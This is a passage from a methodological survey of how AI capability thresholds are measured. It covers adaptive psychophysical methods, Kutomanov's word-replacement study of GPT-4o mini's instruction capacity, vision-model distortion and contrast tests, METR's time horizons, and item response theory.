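### The psi method and its successors

Kontsevich and Tyler's psi method, from 1999, estimates the slope along with the threshold. Each entry in its list pairs a threshold with a slope, and Chopin and colleagues used roughly 100 thresholds with eight slopes each. The update works as in QUEST, but the next load is the one expected to be most informative.

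It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)

For each load the tester could use, the program works out the probability of a pass and the entropy that would remain after a pass or a failure. It then averages the two entropies, weighted by how likely each result is, and picks the load with the lowest average.

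The three thresholds in the example start with an entropy of 1.58 bits.

| Load | Chance of a pass | Entropy after a pass | Entropy after a failure | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 25% | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| 40 | 9% | 1.04 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

The best choice is 10 constraints. A pass with 40 would be very informative, but it is so unlikely that the trial would probably add little information. After the pass with 10 in the example, psi would select 10 again from these four loads, whereas QUEST would select 20.

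When the slope is also unknown, psi spends some trials on loads that reveal more about the slope than about the threshold. Psi-marginal, which Nicolaas Prins introduced in 2013, lets the tester choose which parameters to focus on. To focus on the threshold, it adds up the probabilities of all parameter combinations that share the same threshold before calculating the entropy. The slope can still vary, but the program no longer chooses loads just to learn about it. A tester can treat the lapse rate the same way instead of fixing it at zero.

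*NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) describes QUEST+, which Watson published in 2017, as an extension of psi to trials with more than two outcomes. In a constraint test, the outcomes could be a perfect answer, an answer with a violation and a refusal. A single test could then estimate how both violations and refusals change with load.

All of these methods need a formula for the curve. When a tester raises two loads at once, such as the number of constraints and the length of the text, the formula is harder to choose and the list of possibilities grows very quickly. Bruin and colleagues avoid both problems by training a small neural network to predict success and retraining it after every answer. In simulations, their method matched or beat earlier methods that also need no formula. A tester who raises only one load has little need for it.

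Any of these tests can stop after a fixed number of trials, as Chopin and colleagues did after 60, 90 or 120. A tester could instead stop once 95% of the probability for the threshold lies within a range of, say, two constraints. That range is reliable only if the assumed curve is roughly right and the trials are independent.

### How much adaptive tests save

Adaptive tests differ in what they measure well. The next table shows results from simulations of a two-choice task, with 10,000 runs for each plan. It gives both measures as percentages of the curve's true width, which is the range of stimulus levels over which the success rate makes 98% of its rise.

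| Plan | Trials | Standard error of threshold | Average estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed levels | 100 | 8.6% | 113% |
| Staircase, three in a row | 100 | 7.2% | 111% |
| QUEST | 100 | 5.2% | 66% |
| Five fixed levels | 1,000 | 2.6% | 99% |
| Staircase, three in a row | 1,000 | 2.0% | 100% |
| QUEST | 1,000 | 1.4% | 72% |

QUEST gave the most precise threshold estimates but by far the worst width estimates. It puts nearly all its trials close to the threshold, where they provide little information about the rest of the curve. Fixed plans and staircases needed 400 to 500 trials before at least 95% of runs gave usable estimates of every parameter, including the lapse rate. Fewer than 80% of QUEST runs did so, even with 1,000 trials.

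Constraint tests are more like yes/no tasks, in which success can fall almost to zero. In simulations of yes/no tasks, a single staircase measured the whole curve less well than a fixed plan because it rarely tested levels at both ends. Running two weighted staircases at once, starting from opposite ends of the range and targeting 80% and 20% success, fixed this. From about 300 trials onward, they gave nearly unbiased estimates of every parameter. For the model in the worked example, the 80% staircase would stay around 4 constraints and the 20% staircase around 19.

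In *Slope bias of psychometric functions derived from adaptive data*, Kaernbach found that adaptive tests gave mostly accurate thresholds but biased slopes, which he attributed to each level depending on earlier responses. But in the simulations above, 100 trials overestimated the slope by about 11% with fixed levels and 9% with the staircase, so small samples seem to cause much of the bias with either method. QUEST's much larger slope error comes from testing too narrow a range.

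The elevenfold advantage in accuracy that Chopin and colleagues found for adaptive tests is much larger than the differences in the table. Their simulated vision test had to cover people with anything from excellent to very poor depth perception, so the fixed plan spread nine levels between 1 and 3,000 units. They note that a typical experiment would concentrate its levels near the likely threshold. The fixed plan in the table's simulations did this, and its thresholds were only slightly less precise than the staircase's. Most of the benefit of adaptive testing therefore comes from finding the right range, and a tester who already knows the range gains much less.

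### When success rises before it falls

People judge depth from slight differences between the images in their two eyes, but they can't use differences that are too small or too large. Success therefore rises with the size of the difference and then falls. Methods that assumed a steady rise produced useless thresholds.

Adding a parameter for how quickly success falls after the peak brought every method's median error below 5%. Psi-marginal and a version of it that narrows its search range during the test were the most precise. With 120 trials, the middle half of their estimates spanned about 15.5% of the true threshold. ZEST and the original psi needed about twice as many trials for the same precision.

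Chopin and colleagues also simulated people who answered at random, who should have no measurable threshold. Constant stimuli still produced a threshold in more than half of these tests when the fitted curve was allowed to fall after rising. Psi-marginal produced one in about 4% of tests with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. Allowing for a fall did not worsen psi-marginal's results at 120 trials when the true curve only rose, so Chopin and colleagues recommend allowing for it even when the shape is unknown.

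Language models can have the reverse problem. In Vasileva's test, Claude Opus 4.7's per-constraint rate rose slightly before it fell, so it crosses 80% twice, and a developer wants the second crossing. Below the first crossing, an 80% staircase tends to move towards one constraint, away from the threshold the developer needs. Opus 4.7's rate is so close to 80% there that the staircase would soon move back up, but a deeper dip could keep it near one constraint.

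A tester can check for this by running a few dozen very easy prompts first. If success is lower on these than at moderate loads, the tester can either restrict the staircase to the range where success falls as load increases, or use psi-marginal with an extra parameter for the initial rise.

### Changes for language models

Constraint counts have to be whole numbers, so steps are proportionally large at low thresholds. The smallest possible increase from 4 constraints, for example, is 25%. For proportional steps, the program should store the exact load and round it only when writing the prompt. Otherwise a 15% increase from 2 constraints would round back to 2, and the staircase would never move up. The threshold can still fall between two whole numbers.

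Every trial needs a prompt with a new task, because a staircase that keeps adding constraints to the same task measures the limit for that task, which may be unusually easy or hard.

The tester also needs prompts at every load the staircase might reach. This is easy if a program writes them. Even after excluding contradictory sets, Vasileva's constraint types can form about 24 million sets of 12. If people write the prompts, an adaptive test may need a much larger collection than a fixed grid, because nobody knows in advance which loads the test will reach.

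Speed matters too. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a staircase of 100 trials takes 50 minutes, because each prompt depends on the previous result. A fixed grid can send all its prompts at once, up to the provider's limit. There are several ways to make an adaptive test faster:

- The tester can run ten short staircases side by side with different prompts, then fit one curve to all the results. Each staircase wastes a few trials finding the right range, but the spread of the ten estimates shows how uncertain the threshold is.
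- A staircase can send a batch of prompts at the same load. With two prompts, adding constraints only if both pass gives the familiar 70.7% target. With four, the tester can add constraints after three or four passes, remove them after none or one, and stay put after two, for a target of 50%.
- A Bayesian program can choose loads for a whole batch and update when all the answers arrive. This wastes some trials early on, but much less later, when a single answer hardly changes the probabilities.

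Batches make a 95% target more practical. A tester can send 14 prompts at once and add constraints only if all of them pass. This takes about as long as a single trial, though it uses more prompts than stopping at the first failure.

Interleaved staircases can also serve as a check. Two staircases with the same target should end at the same load, even if one starts very low and the other very high. If they don't, the test may be too short, or the curve may cross the target more than once. Mixing their trials in random order exposes both staircases equally to any change in a hosted model during the test.

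The standard psi method does not account for the cost of a trial, which can depend on the load. In the example above, suppose the loads were thousands of tokens of text instead of constraints, and the provider charged by the token. Testing at 10,000 tokens would reduce the entropy most, but testing at 5,000 would cost half as much and give about 45% more information per token, so it would be the better choice. A tester can include cost by dividing each trial's expected drop in entropy by its price. Cost matters less with constraint counts, because a few extra instructions add little to the length of the prompt.

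The bootstrap from the previous section kept the same loads in every simulation, but in an adaptive test the loads depend on the answers. Each simulated run should therefore repeat the whole procedure, using its own results to choose the next load.

### When a fixed grid is better

For most constraint tests, a fixed grid is probably the better choice, because an adaptive test often saves little. For the model in the worked example and a grid of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 constraints, a prompt at the threshold gives about 2.3 times as much information about the threshold as the average grid prompt, if the slope and lapse rate are known. So 230 grid prompts are about as good as 100 ideally placed ones, and a real staircase never places all its prompts ideally. At one cent per answer, the extra 130 prompts cost $1.30.

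The grid needs more prompts than a staircase, but it also measures the rest of the curve. It gives the 50% and 80% thresholds from the same data, and its easy prompts show the lapse rate. Vasileva used 4,527 prompts, far more than a staircase would need to find the point where a model's success drops below 50%. But a staircase wouldn't have let her compare how quickly different kinds of constraint fail, or measure how often they fail together.

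A grid also makes it easier to rescore saved answers after fixing a faulty checker. Staircase answers can be rescored too, but the faulty results will already have affected which loads were tested, and those loads may be far from the true threshold. The same problem arises when a tester wants to try a second pass criterion. With a grid, every model can also answer the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty don't affect the comparison.

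An adaptive test is worth using when each trial takes a lot of time, labor or compute. An agent may need hours to finish one task, a person may have to grade each answer, or each prompt may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Adaptive tests are also useful when a tester needs many separate thresholds, such as one for each of 36 constraint types in ten languages. Adaptive item banks, which choose from questions whose difficulty is already known, are based on the same reasoning.

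Adaptive tests are particularly helpful when nobody knows the range, as when Arize reran the keyword test on newer models. A staircase that doubled the number of words after each pass would have gone from 10 to 5,120 in nine steps.

About 20 trials of a simple staircase are enough to find roughly where the model starts to fail, and a fixed grid can then cover the range around that point. For the model in the worked example, a rough estimate of 9 constraints might lead to a grid of 1, 3, 6, 10, 16 and 25. Success falls from 94% to 13% across those loads, so the grid covers most of the decline and includes one very easy level for estimating lapses.

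## A full measurement of one model's capacity for rules

Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity*, from October 2026, applies every step described so far to a single model, GPT-4o mini, from designing the task to fitting curves and reporting a limit. OpenAI released the model in July 2024. The paper's results are dated, since Arize has shown that newer models can follow far longer lists of instructions. But Kutomanov published every prompt, answer and fitted coefficient, so readers can check what the reported limit means.

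### Replacing words in meaningless text

The model must rewrite a text by applying a list of word-replacement rules and copying every word that has no rule. One of the published prompts has two rules, which replace "james" with "hang" and "reign" with "steal". Its text has 20 words and begins "reign cab reign luck cab", so the right answer begins "steal cab steal luck cab". A program picks the words at random from a list of 2,220 short nouns and arranges them in lines of ten, so the text has no meaning.

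Each place where a rule applies is a separate trial. In this text "james" and "reign" occur five times each, so the prompt gives ten trials. A trial succeeds if the expected word is at the expected position in the answer. The program also records how far into the answer the word comes and where its rule is in the list.

Following one rule never changes what another requires. Each rule replaces a different word, and no replacement word appears in the original text or is a word that another rule replaces.

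The program compares the answer with the correct text line by line. If the model skips a word, only that line is affected, because the comparison restarts on the next line. If the model skips a whole line, the later lines no longer match, and all their replacements count as failures.

### Nine criteria for measuring load

Kutomanov designed the task to meet nine criteria, and judged earlier tests of instruction following by the same list.

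| Criterion | What it requires | Where an earlier test falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | Each instruction succeeds or fails as a whole | A ban on commas covers every sentence, and one comma counts the same as twenty |
| Independence | Following one instruction doesn't restrict how the model can follow another | Limits on length and on paragraphs apply to the same text |
| Homogeneity | All instructions are equally hard at the same load | IFScale had to balance its word lists because some words are harder to fit into a business report |
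| Computable check | A program knows the one right outcome | FollowBench's judge agreed with experts 88% of the time, but only 67% with a different grading prompt |
| No outside factors | Success doesn't depend on wording or knowledge of the world | Scores on IFEval fell by up to 62% when models had to pass several versions of each prompt |
| Resolution by place | The tester knows where each success and failure occurred | IFScale counts a keyword wherever it appears |
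| Scale | The loads run from almost certain success to frequent failure | FollowBench stops at five constraints |
| Precision | A repeat with new random tasks gives the same result, within the stated uncertainty | A new set of mixed constraints may be easier or harder than the last |
| Protection against memorization | Every test uses fresh random tasks | IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023 |

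Independence is the most important of these for Kutomanov, because adding a constraint to a shared text also changes the task.

Tests of memory, such as finding a value in a long list, come closest to meeting all nine criteria. But their load is the amount of information to search or remember, and the number of instructions stays the same. Tests with realistic constraints do worst, which Kutomanov attributes to their purpose of resembling real use, where instructions overlap and need judgment. The criteria are therefore a good guide to how cleanly a test measures load, but they are little help in judging how useful its results are to a developer.

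### The experiment and the statistical model

GPT-4o mini answered 2,958 prompts with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. This gave 642,430 trials in under six hours and would have cost about $6 at OpenAI's prices.

An adaptive program chose the loads based on the results so far, but Kutomanov keeps its method secret. The paper argues that this doesn't matter because anyone can recalculate the results from the published data. Recalculating can confirm the arithmetic but can't show whether other loads would have given different estimates. They might have, because when a fitted formula is only roughly right, the estimates depend on which loads had the most trials.

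The average prompt contributed 217 trials, so Kutomanov used a mixed model to allow for differences in difficulty between prompts. It predicts the logit of success, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means 50% success and 2.94 means 95%, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by 2.7. The model has this form:

logit = 18.81 − length and position cost − density cost − number cost − list cost + prompt difficulty

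The 18.81 is the logit for a typical prompt under the lightest load. Density is the share of the text's distinct words that have a rule. The number cost depends on how many rules the list contains, and the list cost depends on the applied rule's position in that list.

Prompt difficulty has a standard deviation of 2.4 logits, so a prompt one standard deviation harder than typical has about one-eleventh the odds of success. Because of this spread, average success reaches 95% only when the success rate on a typical prompt is 99.3% (a logit of 4.97).

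Kutomanov first estimated a separate value for each range of a load, such as 5 to 8 rules or 9 to 16, and then fitted a smooth curve through those values. This avoided assuming a shape for any load's effect on performance. The order is sensible when nobody knows how performance declines, though it takes a lot of data.

### What makes replacements fail

| Load | Cost in logits |
|---|---|
| Text length | none up to about 270 words, then 1.6 per doubling |
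| Position in the answer | small at first, then 2.7 per doubling |
| Density | about 1 when one distinct word in 16 has a rule, 9.35 when all do |
| Number of rules | 0.43 per doubling |
| Place in the list | almost none for the first eight rules, about 1 for rules 65 to 128 |

Length and position each lower the model's performance, and their combined effect is close to the larger of the two rather than their sum. At the start of an answer, the model does worse on a long text than on a short one, but deep into the answer only the position matters.

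Kutomanov added density to the model after noticing an odd result. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight distinct words, but nearly all of them right when it had 64, even though the text was longer.

Density matters much more than the number of rules. If a tester raises the number of rules from 8 to 128 for a text with 128 distinct words, the longer list accounts for an extra loss of 1.7 logits and the higher density for 8.3, by the fitted formulas. A tester who adds rules to the same text is therefore mostly measuring density. The effects of density and rule count are easier to separate than those of density and text length, because a very sparse text has to be long.

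GPT-4o mini also followed the last rules in the list worst, which is a little surprising because they are closest to the text in the prompt. The program shuffled the order of the rules, so the result isn't because the later word pairs were harder.

### Losing the place in the text

In 995 of the 2,958 answers (33.6%), GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end of the text. Kutomanov calls this a collapse of the answer. The percentage depends on which loads the adaptive program chose, so it isn't a general failure rate for the model.

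Collapses were more likely when the text was longer and when a larger share of its distinct words had rules. Each doubling of the text length multiplied the odds of a collapse by about 11. When half of the distinct words have rules, Kutomanov's formula gives a 2% chance of a collapse at 250 words, 20% at 500 and 74% at 1,000. When only one distinct word in 16 has a rule, the chance at 1,000 words is about 1%.

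The risk of collapse per line must grow, because a constant small risk would only double the odds when the length doubled, as long as collapses were rare. Kutomanov looked at where the collapses happened and found that the risk increased as the answer went on, while the total length of the text made little further difference.

Prompts with more rules collapsed more often, and all nine prompts with 256 rules collapsed. But at a given density, more rules require a text with more distinct words, and such texts are usually longer. Once Kutomanov accounted for length and density, the estimated effects of different numbers of rules were all within 0.5 logits of zero and followed no trend. That rules out a large effect, though half a logit would still change the odds by a factor of 1.6.

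The model may keep its place by matching the last few words it wrote to the original text and copying what comes next. Replacement words don't appear in the original, so each one breaks the match. This would explain why density matters and the number of rules doesn't, but Kutomanov hasn't tested it.

The result doesn't hold for every model. In the November follow-up on seven models, Kutomanov again found no effect of the number of rules on GPT-4o mini, and found none on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite either. As the number of rules grew, three of the other models kept their place better and two kept it worse.

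The follow-up also separates failures to apply a rule from lost lines, which the October model combines. In October, every replacement after a collapse counted as a failure to apply a rule, so the drop in performance at late positions partly reflects lost lines. The November analysis measures rule-following only where the answer still matches the text.

### Is the capacity a threshold?

The abstract of Kutomanov's October paper defines capacity as "the number of rules held at a given share of right replacements", which sounds like a threshold. Kutomanov's main figure is an "instruction capacity" of 37 to 38 rules at the 95% level, with a margin of about six rules either way. The capacity is 18 to 19 rules when every word needs replacing.

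Kutomanov compares the capacity to an effective dose in medicine and biology. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes the most common version, the ED50, which is the dose where the response is halfway between its lower and upper limits. Putting the ED50 back into the fitted curve gives the halfway response. A threshold works the same way, so putting 37 rules back into Kutomanov's formulas should give a logit near 4.97.

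It doesn't. The hardest rule in a list of 37 is the last one. Under the lightest conditions, length, position and density cost nothing, which leaves two costs:

number cost = 0.43 × log₂(37) = 2.24

list cost = 0.041 × (37^0.74 − 1) = 0.55

logit = 18.81 − 2.24 − 0.55 = 16.0

At that logit, a typical prompt would have about one error in nine million replacements. The average rate over easy and hard prompts would be about two in a million, and the model is far from 95%.

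The capacity comes out at 37 because Kutomanov adds up the list costs of all the rules:

| | Logit for the last rule | Kutomanov's total |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest load | 18.81 | 18.81 |
| Number cost, 37 rules | −2.24 | −2.24 |
| List cost | −0.55 (rule 37 only) | −11.1 (rules 2 to 37) |
| Result | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Needed for 95% | 4.97 | 4.97 |

One more rule uses up the remaining half a logit. But the model's fitted chance of applying rule 37 successfully doesn't depend on the list costs of the other 36. If a longer list makes every rule harder to follow, the number cost already includes that effect.

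Kutomanov acknowledges this in the detailed definition, where the capacity is not the number of rules at which a single replacement falls to the chosen level. The paper instead treats each rule as using up part of a shared reserve. This may be how a model fails, but the experiment doesn't show that the effects of the rules add up this way.

The total isn't an all-pass threshold either, since the product rule multiplies probabilities rather than adding losses in logits. If each rule applied once under the lightest conditions, about 99.99% of answers would have no errors.

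So the capacity is not a threshold in the ordinary sense, and reading it as one misrepresents how the model fails. Kutomanov also reports a capacity of 44 to 46 rules at the 50% level. If the capacities at the 95% and 50% levels were thresholds, success would fall from 95% to 50% with about eight more rules, but the fitted success rate hardly changes over that range.

The same formulas put an ordinary 95% threshold for the last rule near 1,500 rules, but this is far beyond the data. The fit covers lists of up to 128 rules, where the logit is still about 14.4. The vocabulary of 2,220 words could supply at most 1,110 rules, since each rule needs two words of its own. The experiment can show only that the threshold under these conditions is above 128 rules. By Kutomanov's own criterion of scale, the test needed a wider range.

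The lightest conditions also can't be combined in a real prompt. They require a short text in which almost no words have rules, but 37 rules in a 274-word text cover at least 13.5% of its distinct words. If each of the 274 words appears once, the formulas still give the 37th rule a logit of about 8 at the last word, which means more than 99% success on average.

At full density, the ordinary threshold is close to the tested range. For the last rule in the list, near the start of the answer, the formulas give 95% success at roughly 130 rules, compared with the reported capacity of 18 to 19. This estimate is very rough, because an error of one logit would move it to about 70 or 215 rules.

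Kutomanov's "fatigue capacity", by contrast, is an ordinary threshold. It is the position in the answer, about 3,300 words in, at which progress through the text alone lowers success to 95%. The calculation does not include losses from earlier words. A fitted curve like the one Harada and colleagues used could give the same kind of threshold for the number of rules.

The capacity might still be useful for ranking models, as long as nobody reads it as the number of rules a model can follow at 95%. But the ranking would depend mostly on the list cost. Without it, GPT-4o mini's capacity would jump from 38 rules to about five billion. The follow-up's formulas extrapolate even further, implying that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and GPT-4.1 mini could keep their place in a text with more than 10^30 rules.

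### What the design gains and loses

The simple task gives Kutomanov more control than tests with realistic constraints offer. Scoring needs no judge, and the rules can't contradict each other. A tester can vary text length, density and the number of rules separately enough to estimate the effect of each. The results are also easy to reproduce, because six numbers can regenerate any prompt exactly.

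But word replacement resembles few real uses of a language model. A customer-service prompt may contain rules that apply only to certain requests, require judgment or conflict with each other. These are common causes of failure, and the design deliberately removes them. The model must also copy hundreds or thousands of meaningless words without losing its place, a difficulty that most prompts don't have. A developer therefore can't use a capacity of 37 to decide how many rules to put in a customer-service prompt.

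The method also gets expensive for newer models, because they can write longer answers and the test covers the full range of answer lengths. Kutomanov estimates that a full measurement of Claude Fable 5.1 would cost about $9,500, although later measurements could use far fewer prompts once the shapes of the curves are known.

Kutomanov hopes to connect the task to real prompts by "weighing" them. A tester would add a real prompt to the word-replacement task, measure how much accuracy drops, and express the drop as a number of extra rules. This assumes that the prompt's demands affect word replacement in the same way as extra rules, which Kutomanov says still needs testing. Even if that assumption holds, a tester would still have to check that models follow the instructions in "heavier" prompts less reliably, which is what developers want to predict.

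## Item difficulty, task length and image quality as scales for AI thresholds

Kutomanov's loads are all features of a prompt that a program can count. Researchers have also measured thresholds for AI systems on other scales, such as the blur in an image, the time a person needs for a task and the difficulty of a test question. A tester can set the blur directly, but someone has to time people doing a task to find out how long it takes. Researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many other models answer it correctly.

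### Blur, brightness and contrast

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) applied psychophysical methods to image recognition in *PsyPhy*. Their software takes a picture that a neural network recognises and distorts it in small steps, for example by blurring it, covering part of it or changing its brightness. It can also resize and rotate computer-drawn objects. They tested five networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, at 200 levels of each distortion, spaced most closely near the undistorted picture.

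For each kind of object, the software first searched for the picture that the network recognised most confidently. Success therefore started near 100%, and a distortion could only lower it or leave it unchanged. But the curves show each network at its best, and an ordinary photograph would probably become unrecognisable with less blur.

RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed the results with a moving average instead of fitting a formula, but readers can still estimate thresholds from the curves. In one task, each network had to decide which of two pictures matched a distorted one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the objects shrank to 20% of their original size, every network's accuracy fell to about 60% or lower, although the shapes were still clearly visible.

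They also tested 24 people, who performed similarly to the networks in only two of eleven experiments. People usually did better, but the networks did better at low contrast and at high brightness. These comparisons are rough because each person had only five trials per distortion, all at one level, which isn't enough to measure a threshold. In the labelling task, people also chose among only three labels, while the networks chose among 1,000.

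According to *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020), the framework's developers extended it to face recognition in 2018, and DeepMind released Psychlab, which gives people and AI agents the same visual tests.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, came closer to a classical threshold experiment. They showed faint grey patterns to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and asked whether a pattern was visible. They varied the pattern's contrast and fineness. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light and dark repetitions in one degree of the visual field. People are most sensitive to contrast at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

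For each fineness and each wording of the question, the researchers fitted a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers at contrast *c*:

P(yes) = 1 − exp(−(*c*/*α*)^*β*)

The threshold is the contrast at which this equals 50%, or *α* × (ln 2)^(1/*β*). Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a model that needs 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50. With 160 contrast levels, 25 wordings and ten images for each combination, a model answered 40,000 questions at each level of fineness.

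None of the eight open models tested matched both the shape and the height of the human sensitivity curve. Qwen2.5VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but no model had a larger average error in height. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest error, but its correlation was only 0.54. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones.

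These thresholds partly depend on how readily each model says yes, which was also the weakness of yes/no hearing tests. Different wordings of the question referred to different things, such as "a pattern", "a design" or "a noise", and some models often changed their answer with the wording. The fitted formula also has no guess rate, so it assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image. A forced choice between two images would remove most of the bias towards saying yes.

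The contrast levels were also poorly spaced for sensitive models. They were about 0.005 apart, from 0 to 0.8, so only three levels lay between a blank image and a threshold of 0.02. Steps that grow with contrast, like those in PsyPhy, would have put more of the trials near such a threshold.

The curves predicted failures on another task. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed detail from ordinary photographs, one level of fineness at a time, keeping the total distortion equal. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when the missing detail was at the level they detected best. This shows that an artificial test can reveal something about performance on realistic material, but few threshold studies include such a check.

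### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's load by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. The length describes how difficult the task is for people. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

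The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person about a second and others more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The model tries each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

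METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation for the curve. It is the logarithmic logistic from the section on curve fitting, with human time *t* as the load:

success(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The 50% horizon is *h*, and *β* sets the slope. Solving for 80% success gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

With *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which are roughly METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours and the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

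A model's success rate can also differ widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people about the same time vary widely in difficulty.

Horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 110 minutes for o3 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of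 seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold per year.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people but hard for AI models, while others would take people a very long time but are easy for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises this as an objection to measuring difficulty by human completion time, although it also takes METR's clear trend as a sign that the time horizon measures something real.

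METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's own data by replacing the line with a flexible curve that still had to rise, and fitting it to the results of 26 models. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but it hardly differed from METR's for the strongest models.

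The task times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

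The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, rather than multiplying every horizon by the same amount. This may have happened if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

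### Too few long tasks

No task in the 228-task suite was longer than 30 hours, so the best models came close to the end of the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When it left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

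In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks to address this.

The shape of the curve also matters more near the end of the scale. METR's equation has no lapse rate, so occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, as in Wichmann and Hill's example of the observer who blinked. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

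METR then tried several other curves, including one with a ceiling of 99.5%. The 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most reasonable choices of curve gave horizons within METR's published intervals, which were already very wide. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted unseen tasks best, probably because there are too few tasks to estimate each model's slope well.

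### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows how badly a threshold can transfer to different work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly, because the extrapolations are based on a separate index of AI ability.

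METR has long warned against this use. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows a project would be faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend held outside software, in areas such as self-driving and computer use. Growth was similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different. On video-understanding tasks, the time humans took was only weakly related to AI success, so a time horizon is not very meaningful for those tasks.

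The November update also includes tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks of the original kind wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses.

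### Inferring difficulty from other models' answers

Many test questions have no obvious load that a tester could count or time. A medical question and a grammar question, for example, may be equally hard without sharing any such feature. Testers can instead estimate difficulty from the answers, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. They rate a question as hard if few of those who try it get it right, and a model as able if it answers hard questions correctly.

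In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a*, its discrimination, is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When a model's ability, *θ*, equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so its ability is a threshold on the difficulty scale. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-parameter version that adds a guess rate for each item.

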